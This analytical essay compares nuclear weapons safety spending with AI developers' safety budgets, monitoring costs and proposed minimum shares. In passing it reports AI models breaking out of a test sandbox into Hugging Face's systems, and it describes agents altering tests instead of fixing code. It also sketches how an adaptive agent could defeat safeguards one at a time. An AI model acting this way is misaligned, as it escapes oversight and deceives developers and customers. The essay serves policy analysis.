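The warhead at the bottom of the silo was protected by its launch sensors and by the loss of its batteries. No engineer had planned for the batteries to come off, but the sensors were a safety feature that somebody had paid for, as was the switch at Goldsboro. The sensors and the switch are good evidence that some safety spending worked, but they do not show how likely the next accident was to end differently.

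### How much can a clean record prove?

Statisticians can use a record without any detonations to set an upper limit on the risk. Suppose every weapon has the same chance, *p*, of detonating by accident in a year. One weapon kept for one year is one weapon-year. The chance of getting through *N* weapon-years with no detonation is

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

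*p* = 3 ÷ *N*.

This figure is the 95 percent upper bound, meaning that if the true risk were higher, a record as clean as the actual one would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

The yearly totals in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* add up to 76,861 weapon-years from 1945 to 1961. The department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) adds 1,001,362 from 1962 to 2023. *N* is therefore about 1.08 million, and the upper bound is 2.8 in a million per weapon per year.

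The United States had 3,748 warheads in September 2023. For a stockpile of that size, the clean record alone can't rule out a chance of about 1 percent a year that one of the weapons will explode by accident, though the true risk could be far lower.

The official limit on the chance of a detonation under normal conditions is one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. If a weapon serves for 30 years, confirming that it meets this limit would take about 90 billion weapon-years without a detonation, or 24 million years with today's stockpile.

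The official limit of a one-in-a-million chance of detonation per accident is also far lower than the evidence can confirm. If all 32 official accidents could have led to a detonation, the upper bound on that chance is about 9 percent. If only 16 could have, as Schlosser argues, it is about 17 percent. Confirming the official limit would take roughly three million accidents without a detonation.

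Schlosser's longer list would lower the upper bound to 0.3 percent per accident if all 1,000 events had tested a weapon as severely as a plane crash does. The weapons would then look safer in each accident, even though accidents would be more common than the government had admitted. But most of these events probably add little evidence, because a minor handling mistake barely tests a weapon.

The formula also treats all weapons as alike. Many early bombs were safer than it assumes, because crews kept the nuclear core separate, and modern ones have better electrical protection. Counting only 1992 to 2023, after US bombers had come off alert, leaves about 232,000 weapon-years and raises the upper bound for today's stockpile to almost 5 percent a year. Today's weapons are probably safer than the older ones, but the bound is higher because it is based on a shorter record.

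The officials who put off fixing older bombs in the 1970s gave too much weight to the lack of an accidental detonation. According to the National Security Archive, they treated it as a reason to wait for better weapons. At the end of 1975, the record was still consistent with a risk of about one in six each year of an accidental detonation somewhere in an arsenal of 27,519 weapons. The real risk was probably much lower, but the officials could not have learned that from the record. The formula also leaves out the best evidence that something was wrong, because it counts Goldsboro as two uneventful weapon-years.

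### Fewer flights and fewer weapons

The accident record is more useful for showing when the danger fell. The table compares officially recorded accidents with the number of weapon-years in each period. The last row relies on the official position, as Schlosser reports it, that there have been no Broken Arrows since 1980.

| Period | Weapon-years | Official accidents | Accidents per 100,000 weapon-years |
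|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1968 | 282,883 | 31 | 11.0 |
| 1969–1980 | 313,913 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1981–2023 | 481,183 | 0 | 0 |

At the earlier rate, there would have been about 34 accidents from 1969 to 1980. Instead there was one, the explosion of a Titan II missile in Arkansas in 1980. Changes in what officials chose to report might explain some of the drop, but could hardly explain all of it.

Better warheads can't explain it either. Strong and weak links did not enter service until 1977, and they do not prevent plane crashes.

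A more likely cause is that the Air Force stopped flying bombers with nuclear weapons around the clock. This practice, called airborne alert, was meant to ensure that some bombers would survive a surprise Soviet attack. It continued for seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) and ended only after the 1968 crash near Thule. Reese attributes its end to the accidents, the rising cost of the flights, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could do part of the bombers' job.

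Ending the flights therefore made the arsenal safer and saved money on bombers. The government could make this saving because it had already spent heavily on missiles, though not as a safety measure. The change would not appear in a count of safety spending, or would appear as a cut if the flights' safety crews lost their funding.

Airborne alert accounted for only some of the accidents. Many others happened on transport flights, during exercises or on the ground. The military also fixed particular faults. Bombers accidentally dropped weapons over New Mexico in 1957 and South Carolina in 1958. Crews had been removing a locking pin from the bomb rack during take-off and landing so that they could drop the bomb in an emergency, but without the pin a single fault could release it. The military later required a lock that the crew could open and close in flight and that would stay locked if it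 failed.

Keeping fewer weapons in fewer places also lowered the risk. In 1958, George Vest, a political adviser to US forces in Europe, warned that accidents would increase as Western Europe filled with nuclear stockpiles. Two years later, Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, visited a NATO base and saw handlers pull the arming wires out of an atomic bomb as they unloaded it, which started the arming sequence. More training might have helped, but withdrawing the bomb would have removed the danger.

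The United States has cut its total stockpile by 88 percent from the 1967 peak of 31,255 warheads. It has also cut its shorter-range weapons, the kind it had stationed in allied countries, by more than 90 percent since 1991. Dismantling a weapon costs money, but it ends the need to guard the weapon, inspect it and replace its parts.

To separate these causes, the yearly risk can be written as

number of weapons × accidents per weapon × chance of a detonation per accident.

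The stockpile is about one-eighth of its 1967 size. If the accident rate is still at its 1969–1980 level, about one thirty-fourth of the earlier rate, the product of the first two terms has fallen nearly 300-fold, even if warheads are no safer than in 1967. This figure is uncertain because the later rate is based on a single accident. Some of the decline also came from better equipment and training, which cost money. Counting only spending on safer warheads would still leave out most of the measurable improvement.

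### Guarding against unauthorised use

The success of locks and codes is even harder to measure. None of the accidents described in the official list began with someone trying to use a weapon without orders. But a person who gives up the idea because of a lock leaves no record, so nobody knows how many attempts the locks prevented.

There is better evidence that reviewers found and closed dangerous gaps. A history of Sandia's work by William Stevens, a former safety official at the laboratory, describes a review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile. According to the National Security Archive, the review found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch the missile by tampering with metal shields around its launch circuits. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, thought they were not enough, and the Navy eventually had to make changes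 across the fleet that cost millions of dollars.

In this case, the spending removed a specific way of launching a missile without authority. No one knows whether anyone would have tried it, so the spending may or may not have prevented a launch.

Expensive equipment can't make up for people failing to follow basic procedures. In 2007, the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody realised the missiles were there, and they sat unguarded for hours. The incident led to major changes in the Air Force's leadership.

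Schlosser notes that the Minot incident was technically not an accident, since nobody lost or stole the missiles. It happened because people did not check what they were moving, so spending more on strong links or coded locks would not have prevented it. But if someone had tried to take the missiles at Barksdale, the locks might have been the main protection left.

### When a safeguard causes an accident

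The Minuteman warhead fell because airmen had come to repair a security system, which was meant to protect the missile but also gave people a reason to work near the missile.

An invented example shows how such a system could do more harm than good. Suppose a silo has a 10 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a new alarm would halve that to 5 in 100,000. If the alarm needs two repair visits a year, and each has a 5 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident, the visits add 10 in 100,000 and the total risk rises to 15 in 100,000.

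Training can have a similar drawback. To prevent human error in a real launch, the Army planned to practise Pershing II missile countdowns that stopped one second before take-off. Stevens objected that this could make a deliberate unauthorised launch possible. An Army captain solved the problem by fitting the missile's first stage with a device that responded only to a coded signal.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave people little time to correct mistakes. Sagan argued that backups can make such a system harder to understand, hide faults, and encourage people to take more risks because they expect the backups to catch their mistakes.

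One of his examples was the bomber that crashed near Thule. Its crew was monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that, if headquarters lost contact with Thule, they could report whether the base had been attacked. But the bomber carried nuclear weapons, and if it had crashed into the base and one of them had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had few serious accidents. They found that these organisations trained constantly, encouraged people to report mistakes and let those closest to a problem act on it. Backups can work well in such places because people keep checking them. The researchers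 argue that good organisations can make accidents much rarer than Perrow's theory might suggest, without claiming that accidents are impossible.

The US record partly supports both sides. The sharp fall in accidents after 1968 suggests that a complicated weapons programme can become safer. But much of the fall came from doing fewer dangerous things, which Sagan's argument would support over adding more safeguards.

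The military also did not share information about its mistakes widely enough, although the Berkeley researchers considered such sharing an important habit. In 1959, a Sandia study recommended that the Defense Department report all nuclear weapons accidents and incidents to the Atomic Energy Commission. The military's list of about 1,000 such events appears to date from 1967. Neither Stevens nor Robert Peurifoy, who had campaigned to fix the older bombs, had seen it until Schlosser showed it to them decades later.

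## What share of AI development spending goes to safety?

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published an audited figure for the share of its spending that goes to safety. The closest figure is from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. By Anthropic's own count, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. The share can be several times higher or lower when calculated from staff, money or data centres instead.

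A company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts, so its prospectus, the document that describes the offer to investors, might show how much it spends on safety. Anthropic filed one publicly on 26 October (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*). A draft that reporters saw in September described risks on about 80 of its 261 pages (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). But the company did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research (The Indian Express, *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

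OpenAI confidentially filed for a share offering in June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signalled that the company would not go ahead, so investors may have to wait some time to see its accounts.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published the 6 percent figure in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also reported how much of its research AI now does and how closely it oversees its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The sample ran from 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), which gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of safety work. Alignment research tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, and interpretability research studies a model's internal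 workings to explain its behavior.

Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. It counted computing power that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The effect of this rule depends on how much mixed work there is. If *s* is the share that is purely safety work, *m* is the share that serves both aims, and *k* is the fraction of mixed work that the company counts as safety, the published share is

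*s* + *k* × *m*.

Anthropic's rule sets *k* at zero. The table keeps *s* at 6 percent and tries two invented values for *m*.

| Rule for mixed work | If 10% of research computing is mixed | If 30% is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Count none of it as safety | 6% | 6% |
| Count half of it | 11% | 21% |
| Count all of it | 16% | 36% |

In the last column, a company could raise its share from 6 to 36 percent by choosing a different counting rule, without changing any experiments. Anthropic deserves credit for choosing the rule that gives it the lowest share, but another company could defend a different rule and publish a much higher number.

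The safety share also depends on which week is measured, because AI developers use much of their computing power (compute) in a few very large training runs. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in a week, including 60 on one such run and 6 on safety. If it postpones the run and leaves those chips idle, safety's share rises from 6 to 15 percent, because the total falls to 40 units. Anthropic has delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay may well make the public safer, but the percentage would rise because the company did less training, not because it did more safety work. The safety share of nuclear weapons budgets changes in a similar way when the government builds more or fewer warheads.

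Anthropic also reported a safety share of about 12 percent for research carried out by AI. If the compute for this research is part of the same total, it can't be more than half of it, or its safety work alone would exceed the overall safety share of 6 percent. If AI-run research took a fifth of the compute, the safety share in the rest would be 4.5 percent. One likely reason for the gap is that the rest includes the largest training runs. Safety research usually takes less compute than training a very large model, so a company can run many safety experiments and still have a small safety share.

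Compute is a poor measure of safety effort. Anthropic concedes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, a researcher who spends a month working out how a model might deceive its testers uses almost no compute.

Outsiders can't yet check any of these figures. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data and have them monitor such measurements, which would be closer to an audit. The company also expects the numbers to change if AI developers agree to slow down together.

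### Sorting the work into layers

Safety's share of nuclear weapons budgets grows from about 0.2 percent to about a quarter as the definition of safety widens to include guarding and then upkeep. AI spending can be divided into similar layers.

| Layer | What it includes | Nearest lines in the nuclear count |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety research** | Alignment, interpretability, and ways to stop a model from helping people do harm | Surety Technology |
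| **Safeguards and security** | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring of agents, protection of models from theft | Guards, secure transport, protection from tampering |
| **Evaluation and reliability** | Tests of what a model can do, work on reducing errors, training to follow instructions | Stockpile upkeep and assessment |

Anthropic's 6 percent spans more than one row. Most of its examples are safety research, but evaluations belong at least partly in the last row. Developers run some evaluations to find out whether a model could help an attacker and others to find out whether customers will like it, and a single test of programming skill can serve both purposes.

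### Monitoring, and a misleading 20 percent

A better-known figure comes from a safety monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, which adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI introduced it after models being tested for hacking skills broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computer system, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code.

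The 20 percent figure in the headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* is the extra compute needed to monitor a model at work, and it varies with the task. The headline describes it as the share of resources that companies devote to alignment, but the article explains that OpenAI is not spending 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment.

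The monitoring starts with detectors that need little computing, which check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). When they find something suspicious, specialised AI agents examine it and decide what to do. These agents account for much of the extra computing.

The cost to the whole company depends on how much work the system covers. If *v* is the fraction of OpenAI's ordinary compute under monitoring, then monitoring's share of the new, larger total is

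0.2*v* ÷ (1 + 0.2*v*).

Monitoring takes 2 percent of all compute if it covers a tenth of the work, 9.1 percent if it covers half, and 16.7 percent if it covers everything. These shares count the monitoring compute as part of the total. OpenAI first required monitoring for reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and reward) and for evaluations with tools, when the model was at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also required monitoring for all use of a newer model called Astra. If OpenAI keeps such rules as customers move to stronger models, the share of work monitored, *v*, will rise, and so will the cost, which OpenAI has said it will not pass on to customers.

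Monitoring is costly even when agents behave well. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitor screened every action before an agent took it. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 21,000. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. Anthropic still has to pay to screen every action, just as a weapons plant has to pay its guards on nights when nobody tries to break in.

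Even monitoring is not purely a safety cost. For example, a programming agent might alter the tests its code must pass instead of fixing the code. A monitor that catches this protects the developer from a deceptive model and the customer from buying broken software.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, while it strengthened and tested its research systems. By delaying products and reducing sales, the pause may have cost more than the monitoring. That cost would not appear as safety spending in OpenAI's accounts, just as the weapons budget does not include the readiness lost by fitting a weapon with a coded lock.

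### Is teaching a model to follow instructions safety work?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. At this stage, the model may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text. The developers then train it to follow instructions, usually by having people compare several answers to the same request and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred.

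Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described an early version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3 without the training, even though the trained model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The training also reduced false statements and toxic language. The same work made OpenAI's product better and somewhat safer, so any split of its cost between product development and safety would be arbitrary.

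Warhead reliability raises a similar problem. A fresh battery makes a bomb more useful to whoever controls it, and training a model to follow instructions well makes it more useful to whoever gives them, including a criminal, unless the developers also train it to refuse some requests. That would put most instruction training on the "always" side of the always/never problem.

But instructions can also set limits, such as staying inside a test network, leaving certain files alone and stopping when asked. For an agent given such limits, obeying instructions is the "never" half of the rule. A better-trained agent might have stayed out of Hugging Face's systems, though it might also have been better at finding a way in if someone had asked it to.

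An accountant could calculate safety spending by taking what the company spent and subtracting what it would have spent if it cared only about sales. If instruction training costs $100 million and a company with no concern for safety would have spent $90 million, the safety cost is $10 million. This rule is sensible, but it requires the budget of a hypothetical company. The attempt to price safer explosive in the W87-1 warhead had the same difficulty.

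Some developers make a broader claim about mixed work. Anthropic argues that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. OpenAI explains in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it wants an automated AI researcher partly because the same system could work on safety and alignment. The argument has some merit, since researchers need advanced models to study their faults. But accepting it in full would mean counting nearly all AI research as safety spending, and investors and regulators would no longer learn anything from the percentage.

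The argument also assumes that automation helps safety research at least as much as it helps capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an open question and proposes measurements that could help answer it. Until those measurements are available, the prospect of automated safety researchers is a weak reason to count today's capability research as safety.

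### One company, many percentages

The share of spending that goes to safety depends on which total is used. Anthropic, for example, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Its operating costs over the same period were about $17.0 billion, based on revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

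The other inputs are assumptions, chosen only to make the arithmetic possible:

- Half of the spending on compute and infrastructure was for research, and the rest for running Claude for customers.
- The 6 percent from the July week held for the whole six months.
- Anthropic had 2,000 research staff, of whom 400 worked on safety.
- Each of them cost $1 million a year, including shares.

Research compute then cost $4.48 billion, of which $269 million went to safety. Employing safety researchers for six months cost another $200 million, bringing safety spending to $469 million. All research staff cost $1 billion, bringing total research spending to $5.48 billion.

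| Total used | Safety part | Whole | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 400 people | 2,000 people | 20% |
| Total research spending | $469 million | $5.48 billion | 8.6% |
| All employees | 400 people | 5,300 people | 7.5% |
| Research compute | $269 million | $4.48 billion | **6%** |
| All compute and infrastructure | $269 million | $8.95 billion | 3.0% |
| All operating costs | $469 million | $17.0 billion | 2.8% |
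| Six months' worth of long-term computing commitments | $469 million | $40 billion | 1.2% |

Only the figure in bold comes from Anthropic. The same company could truthfully advertise a safety share of 20 percent, and a critic could truthfully put it at 1.2 percent.

Safety's share of total research spending is higher than its share of research compute because, in this example, safety work relies more on people. Staff account for 43 percent of safety spending but only 18 percent of all research spending. Publishing how a company's research budget divides between machines and people would therefore help outsiders interpret a compute share. Chan and colleagues propose such a measure, the capital share of research spending.

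Safety's share of all compute also depends on how compute is divided between research and customers. With safety at 6 percent of research compute, its share of all compute would be 1.8 percent if research used 30 percent of the total, and 4.2 percent if research used 70 percent.

Data-centre investment is the least useful total to compare with today's safety research, because much of the money is for serving future customers. The $40 billion is one-twentieth of the $807 billion in agreements over the coming decade that The New York Times tallied. Some of those agreements are conditional, so Anthropic may spend less. The September draft listed $518 billion in future obligations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and using that figure would raise the share from 1.2 to 1.8 percent.

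None of the shares in the table includes safeguards or security. Adding them could raise the totals considerably, but Anthropic's published figures do not include a cost for either.

Some analysts count publications instead, since anyone can collect them. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. It used an AI model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, then sorted the items into two groups. The method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but a title gives little information about the work, and a short post counts as much as a project that took a year.

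A bigger problem is that companies choose what to publish. They have good reason to share safety findings and to keep methods for building better models secret. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capability projects. Safety would make up 47 percent of its publications but 10 percent of its research. The share of publications is better for tracking one company over time, provided the company doesn't change what it keeps secret.

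### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to use over the next four years.

OpenAI's promise to its safety team was smaller than it sounded, because it was 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and not a share of future compute. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20 units, or five a year. In a year when the company used 200 units, five would be 2.5 percent. Still, the commitment was unusually specific, and it would have given one group of safety researchers a large amount of computing power by the standards of 2023.

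The team lasted about ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

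OpenAI probably did not keep its promise. The public evidence consists of Leike's statement and Fortune's anonymous sources, which agree with each other and with the fate of the team. Because OpenAI had never published a timetable, it could have argued that it still had three years to deliver, but that argument became much weaker once the team no longer existed. Other OpenAI employees continued to work on safety, and some of the compute they used might count towards the original amount. OpenAI published no accounts that would settle the matter.

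The episode also shows that a promised percentage does little to protect a team that has to ask for its resources. OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused or given too little compute to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term work and said that foundational research still took most of its compute and investment. But foundational research includes work on making models more capable, so safety's share cannot be inferred from his answer.

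In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, equivalent to 2.8 percent of its workforce at the end of September, to security, reliability and privacy. At the assumed $1 million each a year, they cost $75 million in six months. Counting all of that as safety spending would raise safety's share of operating costs in the worked example from 2.8 to 3.2 percent.

Counting all the transferred engineers would overstate safety spending. Security engineers can protect a powerful model from theft, but reliability work may only keep Claude running for paying customers, and privacy work protects those customers' data. Still, the transfer is easier to verify than a promise of future compute, and it took engineers away from building products that Anthropic could sell.

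### The call for one-third

The best-known proposal for a minimum share comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), whose authors include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which it describes as comparable to spending on capabilities.

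Developers can often make a model more capable by training a larger one with more compute. The authors argued that this approach will not solve the main safety problems, which are unlikely to disappear as models improve and so need research of their own. These problems include overseeing systems that know more than their supervisors, understanding how models reach their answers, and testing for dangerous abilities. The authors did not know whether researchers could solve them in time, but thought more work would improve the odds because so little had been done. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

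That estimate describes publications across the whole field. It can't serve as a spending share for any company.

The one-third figure is best understood as a judgement about priorities, that safety should be one of the main purposes of AI research, with a budget of similar size to the others. It is not based on the cost of solving these problems. The one-third also covers ethical use as well as the prevention of disasters, and includes evaluation work that some companies might do anyway.

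In the worked example, one-third of six months' research spending would be $1.83 billion, about four times the $469 million that went to safety. To meet the target by moving existing staff and compute, the company would have to take roughly $1.36 billion from other research.

One objection is that safety research could not absorb so much money quickly, because skilled researchers are scarce and doubling a team's budget does not double the number of good ideas. This is a strong argument against reaching one-third within a year, but a weaker one against working towards it. Some of the money could pay for compute, which Leike's team at OpenAI reportedly wanted and could not get.

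A company could also meet the target by reclassifying existing work as safety. If it started from Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute, it would need to reclassify about 27 percentage points of mixed work, and instruction training and product tests might account for much of that. A minimum share would therefore require a common definition of safety work and outside auditors. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard methods for measuring this share.

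Competition is another obstacle. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. A developer that alone moved a quarter of its research budget to safety could fall behind less careful rivals, and might then have less influence over the industry. thezvi reads the public prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A rule that bound every developer would address this problem better than a voluntary target, but a government would first have to decide which developers to cover and how to check their accounts.

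## Are the two kinds of safety spending alike enough to compare?

A regulator that wanted AI developers to spend a minimum share of their budgets on safety might look to nuclear weapons spending for a precedent. People value both technologies for their power, so engineers have to restrain them without making them useless. A bomb with too many locks may fail when the president orders its use, and a model that refuses too many requests is of little use to customers.

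Nuclear weapons and AI systems can both harm people who had no say in building them. After the 1966 crash at Palomares, the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation from Spain, according to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* by Wolfgang (2012), an engineer at Sandia. An AI system that helped someone shut down a hospital's computers would harm patients who had never used it. But the nuclear programme has decades of budgets, accident reports and working devices to learn from, while AI developers have very little of this.

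Some people who work on AI policy already borrow from nuclear surety. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, said the United States and its competitors need to find "effectively the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that each side would want the other to use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the AI systems that companies use internally, cites the Air Force's instructions on nuclear surety and on detecting tampering. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says AI and nuclear technology are alike in their consequences rather than their physics, since failures of either could be catastrophic and irreversible.

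Others reject all or most of the comparison. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) quotes Matheny but concludes that the differences matter more than the similarities. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, say military AI should meet the kind of risk limits that engineers developed for nuclear systems. But they object to talk of an AI arms race, partly because AI is not itself a weapon.

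In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that use the analogy, Hatz (2025) defends it. She finds that it can provide useful concepts and lessons from failed policies, and can make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the technologies are not much alike. But she accepts that they would have to be more alike to justify copying a policy directly. Applying a nuclear budget share to AI would be direct copying, because a regulator who uses the same percentage has to assume that the money buys similar protection against similar dangers. An engineer who borrows the idea of a coded lock from a bomb doesn't need that assumption, because what they build for an AI system can be quite different.

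### Maintaining old solutions or looking for new ones

Much of the US spending on weapon safety goes to keeping existing solutions working. Engineers know how a strong link blocks stray current, and they mainly need to make, test and eventually replace it. Weaver describes nuclear safety as a mature field. AI researchers have no equally dependable way to keep a very capable system within its instructions, so much of their work is a search for methods that may not exist yet. The share of a nuclear weapons budget that goes to safety could therefore easily be too low for AI.

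A fairer comparison would use the decades when engineers invented the nuclear devices. In the late 1960s, Sandia set up a safety department that began testing how fires and crashes affected weapon parts. Its engineers found that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that an impact could force a switch closed. The results shocked them, and within two years they had a new approach to design. This work is much closer to AI safety research, in which a test often shows that an assumption about a model was wrong.

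Budget figures for that period are poor. One of the few programmes with a published estimate is Kennedy's order for coded locks in Europe, at $23.4 million over about two years. Prices rose roughly fivefold between 1963 and 1996, so the locks cost about $60 million a year in 1996 dollars. Schwartz put the average cost of work comparable to stockpile maintenance during the Cold War at $3.6 billion a year. If that figure is also in 1996 dollars, the locks came to between 1 and 2 percent of it. But this counts only one programme, mostly hardware, and leaves out the research at Sandia, so the share for the period could have been several times higher.

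A design change can make an old safety method useless even in a mature technology, which also narrows the contrast with a young one. Crews could keep the nuclear core of an early bomb in a separate container, but from the late 1950s designers sealed the core inside the weapon. Sealed weapons were quicker to use and easier to maintain, and nobody could have inserted a core into a missile warhead in flight. But sealing the core removed the simplest protection against an accident, and strong and weak links entered service only about two decades later.

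AI developers make changes of this sort far more often. A filter that blocks dangerous answers from a chatbot may do little to stop an agent that can run programs and send messages. As long as developers keep adding abilities, AI safety measures may continue to lag behind, much as nuclear safety measures did between the introduction of the sealed pit and that of the strong link.

For the same level of effort, an AI safety budget should also contain more research and less hardware than a nuclear one. Each old bomb needed its own new parts, which is one reason only about half of the US stockpile had modern electrical protection by 1990. An AI company can update a model on its own computers for every customer at once, so a fix costs little to install once researchers have found it. The company loses this advantage if it lets people download the model. Klyman and Piliero point out that nobody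 can then do much to stop the model's spread, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous data.

### A failure that engineers can define

The nuclear safety limits specify both the event to prevent and the highest acceptable probability of it happening. AI has no agreed equivalent. Harmful behaviour might mean helping to make a weapon, deceiving a supervisor, deleting a customer's files or giving bad medical advice, and people disagree about which of these matter most and how often each would be tolerable.

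Khlaaf and Myers West consider this the main gap in AI safety work. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, the level of risk he thought people accept in everyday life. AI developers currently both measure the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable, whereas Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should only measure it and society should decide how much to accept.

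This difference may shrink with time. Carl Walske set the modern limits 23 years after the first atomic bombs were built. Before then, engineers had tried and failed to list every possible accident in advance. In 1964, a bomber carrying five weapons had an accident on an icy runway in Indiana, and the weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat. According to Wolfgang, the designers had not anticipated that combination. Because of such accidents, engineers began to define the outcome they wanted to prevent and look for design principles that would hold however the accident began.

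AI developers could do the same for narrow failures, for example by specifying that an agent must not enter any computer outside an approved list. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear launch, as a benchmark for states that bring AI into nuclear command. Hatz describes a broader proposal, affirmative safety, which would require developers to show that certain risks stay below levels fixed in advance.

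But applying a nuclear weapons limit to AI could be misleading, because AI systems have far more chances to fail. The one-in-a-million limit applies to each accident, and the official US list has only 32 accidents. Anthropic's monitor screened more than a billion decisions in one month. If one in a million of those decisions led to a serious failure, there would be about 1,000 such failures a month.

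The arithmetic behind the nuclear limit is also based on the assumption that nothing is trying to get through the barriers. A fire produces electrical signals more or less at random, but an AI agent can try one route, learn that it failed and try another.

- If both barriers must fail by chance in the same event, as in a warhead, this happens about once in a million events.
- If an agent can work on the barriers one at a time and keep its progress, it needs about 1,000 attempts to pass each one, or 2,000 in total.

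Adding a second barrier makes the warhead 1,000 times safer but only doubles the work the agent must do to get through. Developers can improve on this by limiting the agent's attempts or shutting it down after the first suspicious one, which is why so much of the safety effort in AI goes into monitoring. Warheads don't need this monitoring because their parts don't try to get past the barriers.

AI tests are easier to repeat than weapons tests. Wolfgang notes that proving a one-in-a-million failure rate directly would take tens or hundreds of thousands of weapon parts, more than the programme would ever make. A developer can run a model three million times, and if it never fails, the failure rate in those conditions is probably below one in a million. But real use may not resemble the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises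 a discussion among more than 60 specialists, reports that models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and that their dependence on context makes them hard to certify.

A nuclear safety engineer can argue that a design meets an agreed safety limit and that spending more on it would be wasteful. An AI developer has no such limit, so the share of its budget spent on safety doesn't show how close its systems are to being safe.

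### Who pays for the damage?

The US government orders its nuclear weapons, owns them and pays for much of the damage if one burns. The Department of Defense sets the numerical safety criteria for each weapon, and the Energy Department must implement them. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own safety standards while competing for customers. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to a count cited by Klyman and Piliero.

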